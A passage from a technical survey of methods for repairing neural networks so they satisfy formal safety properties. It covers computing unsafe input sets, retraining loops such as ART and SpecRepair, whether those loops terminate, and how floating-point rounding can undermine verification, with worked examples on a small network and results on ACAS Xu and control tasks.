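The upper bound shows that every x above 2.5 is unsafe. The lower bound shows that every x up to 1.5 is safe, so the outer set is (1.5, 3], three times as long as the true unsafe set.

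*Out of the Shadows* (2025) tightens an outer set by repeatedly removing the inputs proven safe and recomputing the bounds on the rest. In this example, once x is known to be above 1.5, x − 1 is always positive, so the ReLU needs no relaxation and the next round gives (2.5, 3] exactly, though larger networks rarely yield an exact set so quickly.

Other methods split the problem to close the gap. *PREMAP* (2024) computes inner and outer sets for any chosen output condition, including the forbidden one. On a vehicle-parking network, its inner sets covered 92% to 96% of the target set and took little more than a second to compute, while an exact method took over 3,100 seconds.

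*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The method splits on individual ReLUs because splitting the input space works badly when there are many inputs. After a split, that ReLU is represented exactly on both sides. In one application, the inputs are all the ways an attacker could alter a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in a small image. The program proves that its sets are correct but estimates their volumes by sampling. With 2,000 samples, the confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

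Marzari and colleagues allow the set itself to be slightly wrong. Their program, RF-ProVe, tests 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate those that meet the chosen condition from those that don't. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. The program then tests more random points in each box that appears to contain only inputs that meet the condition, and rejects the box if any point fails.

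If less than a fraction R of a box meets the condition, the chance that n random points from it all pass is less than Rⁿ. With R = 0.995, 1,379 points are enough to bring this chance below 0.1%. The calculation needs no information about the network's structure, but it applies to each box separately, so a program that tests thousands of bad boxes may still accept a few.

The table shows results for VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, and DubinsRejoin, an aerospace control task. In each case the target is the set of inputs that lead to a particular action, but the computation would be the same for forbidden outputs.

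| Task | Method | Pieces | Target set covered | Wrongly included | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| DubinsRejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The exact method here is a program from 2020, not Veritex, so its running time probably makes exact analysis look slower than it has to be. Both approximate methods stopped at about 90% coverage on VCAS because Marzari and colleagues set that target. For repair, the roughly 10% they missed matters more than the few inputs they wrongly included. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a similar method to find training examples and check each sampled input before training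 on it. A wrongly included input wastes only a little time, but an unsafe area that the boxes miss may go uncorrected. They use a verifier for the final proof of safety.

Guaranteed bounds are also possible when some inputs are more likely than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, consider inputs with Gaussian noise and sort boxes of inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the chance that the network behaves safely, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Their program uses random samples to place its cuts near the boundary, but a verifier checks every box, so the bounds hold even if the samples are unrepresentative.

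For one property on nine ACAS Xu networks, the two bounds were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart after at most six and a half minutes. Plain halving had not finished after two hours on any of the nine. The rocket controller was harder, and in the worst of four cases the bounds were 65 points apart, too far to show much about its safety. The program ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001, so a longer run with a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues computed exact unsafe sets for controllers of the same size and the same two properties, but this took minutes, compared with about half a minute for Li and colleagues' program.

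Almost all the exact methods require piecewise affine networks, such as ReLU networks. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer sets for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs. Albool and Shoukry also applied their method to TinyBERT, a small language model, by training a polynomial network to imitate part of it. The guarantee covers only the imitation, and they could check how closely it matches TinyBERT only by experiment.

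## How are the unsafe inputs used to retrain a network?

Gradient descent needs a finite list of inputs, each with a target output, but reachability analysis returns an infinite set of unsafe inputs without target outputs. Yang and colleagues use the corners of the unsafe set as the inputs and the nearest safe outputs as the targets. They train the network on these pairs, recompute the unsafe set, and repeat until it is empty.

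### From corners to targets

The analysis has already computed the network's output at every corner of the unsafe set. From a forbidden output y, the program finds the shortest step Δ to the edge of the forbidden set, then goes slightly farther in the same direction. The target is

y + (1 + α)Δ,

where α is a small positive number.

Suppose an ACAS Xu property says that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, but the network gives it 1.0, "weak left" 1.2 and the other advisories at least 2. The shortest step to the edge of the safe region moves the two lowest scores to 1.1, where they tie. With α = 0.1, the targets are 1.11 for "clear of conflict" and 1.09 for "weak left", so the network learns to advise "weak left", which was its second choice. That advice satisfies the property, but the method doesn't check whether it is the best turn to make. An engineer can also choose the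 target by hand. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* retrains a cruise controller with full braking as the correct answer for every unsafe state the verifier finds.

In the small network, the unsafe set (2.5, 3] has corners at 2.5 and 3. The output at 2.5 is already −0.5, so only x = 3 needs correcting. Suppose only w can change and the loss is the squared difference between the output, 3 + 2w, and its target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step removes 80% of the remaining difference. If the target is −0.5, the output goes from −1 to −0.6, −0.52 and −0.504, and never becomes safe. With α = 0.1, the target is −0.45, and the output is −0.56 after one step and −0.472 after two, which is safe. The weight has then moved from −2 to −1.736, slightly farther than the −1.75 that the property requires.

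The margin works only if the target stays fixed for several steps. The margin is a fraction of the remaining distance, so it would shrink if the program computed a new target after every step. The outputs would then be −0.56, −0.507 and −0.501, and again would never quite become safe. Yang and colleagues train for 200 passes through the data between analyses.

They argue that the corners represent the whole unsafe set because the forbidden output farthest from safety always lies at a corner. This is true when a single inequality defines the forbidden outputs, but not in general. Suppose the small network had to avoid only the outputs between −0.9 and −0.5. The unsafe inputs would run from 2.5 to 2.9, and the outputs at both corners would lie on the edge of the forbidden set, so training would have no error to reduce there. Yet the network would still be unsafe, since at x = 2.7 the output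 is −0.7, which is 0.2 from the nearest safe value. The next analysis would detect this but return the same two corners. Several inequalities also define the forbidden sets in ACAS Xu, although this did not prevent any repair in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### Two versions of the loop

In the 2021 version of the method, Yang and colleagues add the corrected pairs to the original training data and continue training on the combined set. They also add corners of the safe pieces with their outputs unchanged, which gives the network examples of behavior to preserve. The loop ends when the analysis finds no unsafe inputs and the network's accuracy is above a chosen threshold.

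The 2022 version uses the distance to safety as the loss, summed over all the corners of the unsafe set. It needs no training data, which is useful for networks like ACAS Xu whose data is not public. Using every corner also avoids searching for the worst one. However, the number of corners in an area depends on how finely the linear regions divide it, so a small area with many regions can influence training more than a large area with few.

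If training data is available, the 2022 version can combine the distance with the error on that data, in proportions the user chooses. Yang and colleagues call this "minimal repair" and define the aim as the smallest change in the weights, but the extra term measures the error in the network's outputs. It therefore protects behaviour more directly than a limit on the weights would. Yang and colleagues warn that the two terms can conflict, because preserving the old outputs may slow the removal of the unsafe ones.

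### Training on bounds instead of exact sets

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) had already combined training with over-approximation. Its program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a set of inputs, finds the output within those bounds that is farthest from satisfying the safety property, and uses that distance as the loss. Once the loss reaches zero, the network is certain to satisfy the property. Gradient descent can reduce this loss because the bounds are computed from the weights with operations that have gradients almost everywhere.

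Loose bounds can cause training to correct faults that don't exist, so ART splits the input set as it trains. In each round, it picks the parts with the largest losses and cuts each in half along the direction that seems likely to reduce the loss most.

In the small network, with interval bounds on the whole of [0, 3], the loss reaches zero only when w rises to −0.25. If the program splits the set in half, it can use the fact that the first node outputs at least 1.5 on the right-hand half, so w = −1 is enough. With four equal parts, −1.375 is enough, and with eight, −1.5625. Each doubling halves the gap to −1.75, the value the property actually requires.

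Lin and colleagues describe a car that tracks an object's speed and direction and decides whether to report or ignore it. The property forbids ignoring objects ahead that are stationary or getting closer. On the whole input set, the interval bounds give a loss of about 8.4. After the set is cut once along each dimension, the largest loss in any of the four parts is about 6.5, so no real input can violate the property by as much as 8.4. Training reached zero loss after 11 rounds, when the program had divided the input set into 76 parts.

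For ACAS Xu, they used tighter bounds than simple intervals. Because the original data is not public, they sampled 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the networks' input space and labelled them with the original networks' advice. ART made all 36 networks they counted as unsafe satisfy their properties, taking an average of 69 seconds each, and the resulting networks agreed with the originals on 96.1% of the test inputs. Without splitting, ART succeeded on 34 of them.

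They also ran ART on the nine networks that were already safe. Agreement with the originals averaged 96.25%, so the method changed nearly 4% of the advice even where no repair was necessary. Loose bounds may be one reason, and training on only 10,000 sampled inputs may be another.

ART can also improve a network without fully repairing it. On a task of predicting whether two vehicles will collide, Lin and colleagues trained a network to satisfy 500 properties, each covering the area around one data point. An existing network for the task satisfied 328 of them and was 99.87% accurate. ART's network satisfied 481 and was 96.83% accurate. Without splitting, ART's network satisfied 420 and was 86.3% accurate, so the tighter bounds from splitting improved both safety and accuracy.

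### Results on ACAS Xu

Yang and colleagues compared their 2022 method with ART on the 35 ACAS Xu networks they found unsafe. They attribute the count of 36 in other papers to rounding errors. They created their training and test data the same way as Lin and colleagues, so "agreement" in the table is the share of 5,000 test inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original.

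| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Distance to safety alone | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Distance and training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The version that trains on the distance alone used no training data and one setting for all the networks. On average, it changed the advice on about 13 of the 5,000 test inputs, whereas ART with splitting changed it on nearly 190. The figures for the version with training data are somewhat flattering, because Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best result.

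Agreement measures how much of the original network's behaviour the repair preserved, not whether the new advice is good. The test treats the original network as correct even where it violates a property. The test inputs also cover the whole input space, so few of them are likely to be in the areas that needed repair. Most of the violations concern φ₂, which only requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score, so a network can be made to satisfy it without changing any of its advice. This may be how some of the repaired networks reached 100% agreement.

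Yang and colleagues also looked at a network that violates φ₂ but satisfies φ₃ and φ₄. Their repair hardly changed the network's reachable set for φ₃ and φ₄, whereas ART changed the whole set. During ART's training, accuracy at first fell sharply, in some cases below 20%, and then recovered. Yang and colleagues suspect that ART first changes the network a lot to make it safe, then uses the training data to recover its old behaviour.

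The exact analysis makes the running time much less predictable. Yang and colleagues' method took one hour and two hours on the two networks with large input sets, but between 7 and 230 seconds on each of the other 33. ART with splitting took about 90 seconds on each of the two slow cases, about as long as on the others.

### Networks with training data

To test the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks for HorizontalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system based on early versions of ACAS Xu. The training data is public, so they could measure accuracy against the advice the networks were supposed to learn. Eleven networks violated at least one of three properties, and the method repaired all of them. Nine repairs took less than a minute each, and the slowest took 18 minutes and 14 rounds.

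Accuracy rose in ten of the eleven networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points in the other. The repairs included more training on the original data, which may account for the gains. Repairing one property never caused a network to violate another. Yang and colleagues think this is because the properties cover widely separated parts of the input space.

### Repairing a rocket controller

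The simulated rocket's controller learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving rewards. There are no correct outputs to train on, and moving an action to the nearest safe value could make the rest of the landing worse. Yang and colleagues therefore use the corners of the unsafe set as starting positions. The controller attempts a landing from each one and, whenever it takes a forbidden action, receives a penalty as large as the lowest reward in its earlier training. Training mixes these new attempts with records of the old ones so that the controller does not lose its ability to land.

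The two properties apply when the rocket is tilted 6 to 20 degrees and turning farther in the same direction. The main engine's angle, the side thrusters, or both must then act against the tilt. Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 repairs succeeded, taking two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes.

Performance was the average reward over 1,000 landings. It rose in 11 of the repairs and fell in four, with changes from −16.5% to +8.8%. A drop of 16.5% is substantial, although the paper describes the losses as trivial, and the program accepted it only because the limit was set at 20%. The same controller improved by 8.5% in another of its five repairs, so the result depends heavily on chance. Repeating the repair and keeping the best safe controller would be an easy improvement.

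Repairing one property occasionally made the controller violate the other, which did not happen with HorizontalCAS. Yang and colleagues explain that the two input sets are close together but require opposite actions, so correcting the controller on one set can change its actions on the other. They also note that training doesn't always converge, which affects whether the loop is guaranteed to end.

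### Adding counterexamples one at a time

Retraining can begin with a single counterexample for each property, rather than the whole unsafe set. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) searches for the one with the worst violation. It turns the property into a function that is negative wherever the network violates it. For the small network, this function is y + 0.5. A general-purpose optimiser looks for the function's minimum over the input set and would ideally return x = 3, where the value is −0.5. Correcting that input is enough to repair the network, whereas correcting 2.6 and then 2.8 was not. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that training on the worst counterexample led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first one found.

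Their program, also called SpecRepair, then continues ordinary training with a penalty added to the loss, equal to the size of the violation multiplied by a weight μ, which starts at 1. If the counterexample is still unsafe after training, μ doubles and training resumes. Suppose the small network's error on its training data is 10(w + 2)², so any change from w = −2 increases it. With μ = 1, the total loss is lowest at w = −1.9, which gives an output of −0.8 at x = 3. With μ = 2, it is lowest at w = −1.8, and the output is −0.6. With μ = 4, it is lowest at w = −1.75, and the output is exactly −0.5.

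When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed, the loop continues. Usually the verifier runs only once, which saves time because verification is much slower than the search.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 repair problems from 34 unsafe ACAS Xu networks, with a three-hour limit per problem. All but three concerned φ₂. SpecRepair solved 28 of the 36, ran out of time on six, and produced two networks that the verifier could neither prove safe nor show to be unsafe. The median repaired network agreed with its original on 99.5% of inputs, and the median repair took 573 seconds.

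A rival program, nRepair, sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It solved 29 problems in a median time of ten seconds, but its median agreement was only 87.6%. The solver-based method of Goldberger and colleagues ran out of time on every problem.

SpecRepair also works on image classifiers, whose input sets have far too many corners for the method of Yang and colleagues. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, each property required the network to give the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. SpecRepair repaired all 100 cases, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. It solved all ten problems when the properties covered ten images at once, and three of four when they covered 25. For a classifier with 3,072 inputs, trained on small colour photographs, it solved 88 of 100 cases, with a median time of more than an hour.

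Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, shows that retraining can work even when the verifier doesn't search for the worst violation. In each round, the verifier returns one counterexample for each property that the network violates. A quadratic program finds the smallest change to the outputs that satisfies the property, much as Yang and colleagues look for the nearest safe output. Muraro then adds ten copies of the corrected example to the training data, each with slightly different outputs that satisfy the property, and trains for one more pass before verifying again. The variations probably also move the targets away from the edge of the forbidden set, where the smallest change alone would put them.

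Muraro used 40 HorizontalCAS networks with three inputs and 248 ReLUs each. The method made all 40 satisfy six properties at once. This took about 14 rounds on average, with each round lasting a few seconds. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 8.1 points in the worst case. Two other properties took longer because they partly contradicted the training data. Each applied to eight networks, and the repairs needed about 45 rounds on average and up to 109.

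### Single points or whole regions?

Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training on points and training on sets. On eight ACAS Xu networks, they replaced ART's bounds with individual inputs and kept the distance to safety as the loss. One experiment used 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input sets, and the other used every counterexample a verifier returned. Both failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and some of the networks also became much less accurate. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample experiment after 20 passes because it was no longer improving.

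Making some inputs safe can make others unsafe, so training may continue without making progress. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) calls this the "whack-a-mole" problem. Knowing the whole unsafe set reduces this risk because the program can correct many parts of it at once. A correction can still create new unsafe inputs elsewhere, as happened with the rocket controllers.

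Later results suggest that Lin and colleagues' test underestimated how well retraining on single counterexamples can work. SpecRepair solved most of its ACAS Xu problems, and Muraro's method solved all of its own. Their training setups probably explain the difference. SpecRepair chose the worst violations and increased the penalty until they disappeared, while Muraro's networks had only three inputs and a full set of training data.

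On ACAS Xu, repairs using exact regions were still more reliable, succeeding in 35 of 35 cases, compared with 28 of 36 for SpecRepair. Agreement was nearly the same, with a mean of 99.7% for Yang and colleagues' distance loss and a median of 99.5% for SpecRepair. Both approaches had trouble with large input sets. The two networks that took Yang and colleagues one and two hours to repair have faults in φ₇ and φ₈, and SpecRepair repaired neither fault. Two of SpecRepair's eight failures occurred because the verifier returned no conclusive result, so a stronger verifier might have narrowed the gap.

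The exact unsafe set seems worth computing for networks with only a few inputs. Single counterexamples are more practical for images, because computing the exact set is infeasible and the verifier can still provide the final proof.

### Reachable sets as part of the loss

In recent work, Chung and Kousik try to train directly on reachable sets without dividing them into a huge number of pieces. They represent the exact reachable set as a hybrid zonotope, which describes a set with continuous variables and variables that can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU adds one of these two-valued variables, so the description grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs. The number of possible combinations of their values grows exponentially, and a mixed-integer solver has to search through them. Both the input set and the forbidden set can be non-convex.

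The loss depends on the inputs instead of the distance between outputs. It equals 1 − r, where r is the smallest factor by which the input set can be scaled around its centre and still produce a forbidden output. The solver finds r. If r is less than 1, even a smaller input set would be unsafe. If r is more than 1, the network is safe on the original set and on somewhat larger ones.

The small network's input set, [0, 3], is centred at 1.5 and extends 1.5 to either side. The nearest unsafe inputs begin at 2.5, so r = 2/3 and the loss is 1/3. With w as the only free weight and a learning rate of 0.1, three training steps change the output at x = 3 from −1 to −0.8, then −0.55, then −0.22. Unlike the squared distance, this loss doesn't flatten as the network approaches safety, so it needs no added margin. But it overshoots, moving w to −1.61 when −1.75 is enough.

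A network could satisfy such a loss by always giving the same safe output, so Chung and Kousik designed the loss to be combined with other training goals. Their method handled networks of up to 240 neurons, fewer than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. They report that it was much faster than their earlier method, which needed exponentially more computation as the network grew.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses ordinary zonotopes, which are less precise but need no two-valued variables. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding each vector in a list, scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. A layer's weights transform the centre and the vectors separately, so passing a whole set through the layer takes little more than a few matrix multiplications. The method simultaneously trains and verifies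 a network that serves as a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

Retraining a whole network can take too long if the requirements change while it is in use. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) studies systems that meet new obstacles one after another. Retraining the whole certificate often became infeasible, but repairing it only near each obstacle restored safety within the time limit every time. Sometimes no repair existed when the repaired area was too small, and the program could run out of time when the area was too large.

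## What is guaranteed about the repaired network, and is the search sure to end?

The retraining programs stop only when a verifier or a reachability analysis finds no more unsafe inputs. Any network they return is therefore safe, but they may never return one. Most solver-based methods do stop, but some guarantee safety only on part of the input set.

A method is sound if every network it returns satisfies the property, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists among the changes it allows. A repair is minimal if no smaller change would be enough, with size measured in the weights or the outputs. It is local if the outputs stay the same away from the fault. A method terminates if it always stops after a finite number of steps, with or without a repair.

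Soundness and completeness don't ensure that a repair is useful. If the last layer can change freely, setting its weights to zero and its biases to a permitted output makes the network safe, because it then gives that output for every input. Minimality and locality are meant to rule out such repairs.

| Method | Satisfies the property | Finds a repair if one exists | Smallest change | Outputs elsewhere unchanged | Ends |
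|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for the last layer | On the listed inputs | Among changes to that layer | In the weights | No | Yes |
| Linear program for a decoupled network | On every region included | Among changes to one layer's value weights | In that layer's weights | No | Yes |
| REASSURE | On every patched region | Yes, if the permitted outputs form a convex set | In the outputs, among repairs that are linear on the region | Away from the patched regions | Yes |
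| Max-SMT with a few free weights | On the whole input set | Among changes to those weights | No | No | In theory, but it can take too long |
| Retraining with a final proof | On the whole input set | Not guaranteed | No | No | Not proved |

Whether a method is complete depends on which changes it allows. Fu and Li list decoupled networks as incomplete, because the linear program can fail where a patch would succeed. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove the same method complete, but only for changes to one layer's value weights. They also prove that their program stops in time polynomial in the number of key points, although that number can grow exponentially.

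*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* proves that its search for a controller repair ends. Unless the solver runs out of time, the search finds a repair whenever the actions it considers include one that can be shown to be safe using the method's approximations.

### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius and colleagues studied whether a loop that alternates between finding and correcting counterexamples must end. They treated repair as robust optimisation, in which a choice has to satisfy a constraint for every value of some uncertain quantity. Here the uncertain quantity is the input x, and repair chooses the parameters θ that minimise the objective J(θ) while keeping s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x. The function s is negative exactly when the output is forbidden, like the function that SpecRepair minimises (y + 0.5 for the small network).

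The loop replaces this problem with two easier ones. The first minimises J subject to the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. The second keeps θ fixed and searches for the input with the lowest s, which is the worst counterexample. If the lowest s is zero or more, the network is safe and the loop ends.

When the loop ends, its result is also optimal. A finite list of constraints rules out fewer networks than the full set does, so the best network for the list is at least as good as the best repair. If that network also satisfies the full set, it is a best repair. In the small network, let J be (w + 2)². The loop starts at w = −2, finds the worst input, x = 3, and moves w to −1.75. The verifier then finds no violation, so moving w to −1.75 is the smallest sufficient change.

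This proof assumes the program solves both problems exactly. SpecRepair and similar programs correct the counterexamples with gradient descent, which may not find the best weights even for a short list.

### Cases in which the loop must end

For a linear model, where s is linear in x, the loop always ends if the input set is a bounded shape with flat sides. Whatever the weights are, s is lowest at a corner of the input set, so the verifier returns a corner. Once a corner is on the list, every later model is safe there, and the verifier can't return it again. Because the input set has finitely many corners, the loop eventually runs out of counterexamples.

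Boetius and colleagues extend the proof to single ReLU and sigmoid nodes whose input set is a box. If the other inputs are fixed, raising one input can move the node's output in only one direction, so the worst point is again a corner. A ReLU can output zero over a whole area, making many inputs equally bad, and the proof assumes that the verifier then returns a corner. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so repairing one node for one property takes at most 32 corrections.

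The same reasoning applies to a whole ReLU network if the repair doesn't move the linear regions, as when it changes only the last layer. If the permitted outputs form a convex set, at least one of the worst inputs is always a key point, and there are finitely many key points. When all the layers can change, the regions move and this argument fails.

Boetius and colleagues applied the result for linear models to repair models that help a database find its records. Each model has one input, so each property needs only two constraints, one at each end of its interval, and a quadratic program can handle the whole problem at once. With the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied their properties after repair, compared with 58% for SpecRepair. Presumably no repair exists for the other 28%, since the program includes every constraint.

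### Cases in which it can run forever

If the input set is unbounded, the loop can continue forever even though a repair exists. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, the network has two outputs and only one parameter, θ, can change:

y₁ = ReLU(2 − ReLU(θ)),

y₂ = ReLU(ReLU(θ) − ReLU(x + 2)).

The property requires y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real number x, and J is y₁, which doesn't depend on x. Setting θ = 1 repairs the network because y₁ is then 1. But J drops to zero when θ is 2 or more, and y₂ alone must then be at least 1.

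Suppose the loop starts at θ = 2. The verifier can return x = 0, where both outputs are zero. Raising θ to 3 corrects that input and keeps J at zero, but both outputs are now zero at x = 1. Raising θ to 4 moves the fault to x = 2, and so on without end. If x could be at most 10, the loop would stop when θ reached 13.

Even with a bounded input set, the search may never end if the verifier can return any counterexample instead of the worst one. For example, the model y = θ − x, with x between 0 and 1, might be required to keep y from being negative. J is the absolute value of θ, so the loop starts at θ = 0 and always sets θ to the smallest value that corrects the inputs found so far. The only minimal repair is θ = 1, and a verifier that returns the worst input would return x = 1 first. But a verifier that can return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward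 1/2. Each input is a real counterexample when it is returned, but θ never reaches 1/2.

### The open case

Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the search is sure to end for a ReLU network with a bounded input set and a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample. This case matters most in practice. The ACAS Xu properties have bounded input sets, and so do requirements that a classifier give the same answer for all images close to a given one. The proof for linear models doesn't apply because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move when the weights change. The example with an unbounded set doesn't apply either, because it needs counterexamples that grow without limit. No later work appears to have answered the question.

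A safety margin can guarantee that the loop ends. Suppose each correction must make s at least ε on every listed input, while the verifier looks only for inputs where s is negative. Suppose also that the weights must stay within fixed limits, so that s changes by at most L for each unit the input moves. Any new counterexample is then more than ε/L away from every listed input. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded set, so the loop must stop, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

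For y = θ − x, L is 1, so a margin of 0.1 allows at most ten corrections. With many inputs, the limit can be far too large to be useful. The argument also holds only if the program can always correct the whole list or prove that doing so is impossible, but gradient descent can do neither reliably.

In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues never saw the loop run forever. They compared a verifier that finds the worst counterexample with one that stops at the first it finds. On 34 ACAS Xu networks, using the worst counterexample took fewer rounds in 79% of cases, but stopping at the first was faster overall in 97%. On 50 repairs of a digit classifier, the figures were 56% and 86%. Searching for the worst counterexample usually added more time than the reduction in rounds saved.

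One compromise is to search for counterexamples with a program that cannot prove safety. On the digit classifier, one such program was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stops early, and it sometimes found worse violations. The verifier was still needed for the final proof, and it often found a few more counterexamples first.

### What a proof of safety leaves out

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. To check everything else, researchers usually compare the old and new networks on a sample of inputs, which can miss rare side effects.

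*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) shows how rare errors introduced by a repair can be. A language model removed 16 flaws from networks that make clinical decisions, changing a median of three parameters per repair. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the 16 repairs caused no new errors. The researchers then tried about 20 million more requests per repair and found that two of those 14 had each made one previously correct decision wrong.

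The two repairs that had already caused errors did so at rates of 3 and 38 per million in the larger search. Even at 38 per million, a random test set of 10,000 requests would miss the errors about two times in three. A scripted repair that was given the rule the network had broken did more damage, causing new errors in 6 of 18 networks and up to 5,074 in a single network.

### Rounding

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Yang and colleagues found 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks, and attributed the difference from the 36 found by others to rounding. If a network barely satisfies or barely violates a property, the verdict can depend on which program checks it.

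The errors are not always tiny. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a common replacement for sigmoid functions that takes less computation. In 32-bit code, SoftSign can decrease as its input increases, which never happens in exact arithmetic.

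Rounding can cancel a repair. REASSURE switches its patches on with terms of the form ReLU(γd + 1) − ReLU(γd), where d measures how far inside the region an input lies. Each term should equal 1 inside the region. The proof that the patch is local requires a large γ, but once γd exceeds about 17 million, 32-bit arithmetic can round away the added 1, which removes the patch. In the small network, a γ of 10 million would remove the patch at x = 3, where it is needed most. The γ of 10 in the earlier example doesn't cause this problem.

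Verifiers can make mistakes for the same reason. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network.

Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors and correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic. But the network in use also rounds, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the hardware and software, so these bounds may not hold for it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested missed this in at least one network. They suggest that bounds could be reliable if the verifier accounted for the exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules of the system in use.

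Those networks were designed to mislead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) suggests that the danger is much smaller for ordinary networks. Murray tested a program that uses exact arithmetic to certify that every image within a given distance of another gets the same label. On three normally trained image classifiers, some certificates were false, but only for distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary images found no false certificates. After Murray changed the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates.

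Murray then developed a check that calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires a margin that is larger by a matching amount. It takes milliseconds per input and rejects few additional images on most of the classifiers. A similar margin would protect a repair that leaves the network exactly at the limit.

As another safeguard, the verifier can supply evidence that a simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes this evidence as exact fractions, so users don't have to trust the solver. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic, and exact calculation would be slower. Such certificates can expose a verifier's mistakes, but they still describe the network under exact arithmetic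 and don't account for the rounding that occurs when it runs.

Rounding the weights themselves after a repair changes the problem again. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* recommends that repair tools state whether they search for exact weights or weights on a finite grid.

### Keeping the other properties

Repairing a network to satisfy one property can make it violate another, so an engineer has to check all the properties again after every change. A separate team, Yang, Chi and colleagues, presented a verifier called DeepInc in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). To save time, DeepInc reuses its earlier work when the weights change slightly.

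A solver such as Reluplex proves a property by splitting the problem into branches, according to which ReLUs are active, until it finds a contradiction in every branch. Each contradiction comes from a linear equation that can't hold within the known bounds. DeepInc returns to the same branches with the new weights, rebuilds the same equations and recalculates the bounds. It needs a new search only in branches where the contradiction no longer holds. If the old search ended with a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same branch and nearby branches.

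Suppose a solver splits on the second node to prove that the small network never outputs more than 1.1. With that node off, y = x, which is at most 1. With it on, y = 2 − x, which is also at most 1. Changing w to −1.75 leaves the first case unchanged and makes the second y = 1.75 − 0.75x, which is still at most 1, so the same split proves the bound for the changed network.

DeepInc was usually faster than starting again, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the change. It did worse when a small change in the weights had substantially altered the network's behaviour.

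For repair, DeepInc's developers combined it with ART, the method that trains on output bounds. They limited how much the weights could change, so that other properties would probably still hold, and used DeepInc to check whether the violated property now held. They report that this preserved more properties than existing methods did, especially requirements that small input changes not alter the answer. The limit alone doesn't guarantee that any other property holds, so the verifier still has to check each one that matters.

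### Overruling the network while it runs

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, keep the original network and add corrected copies of it only for the parts of the input set where the original may be unsafe.

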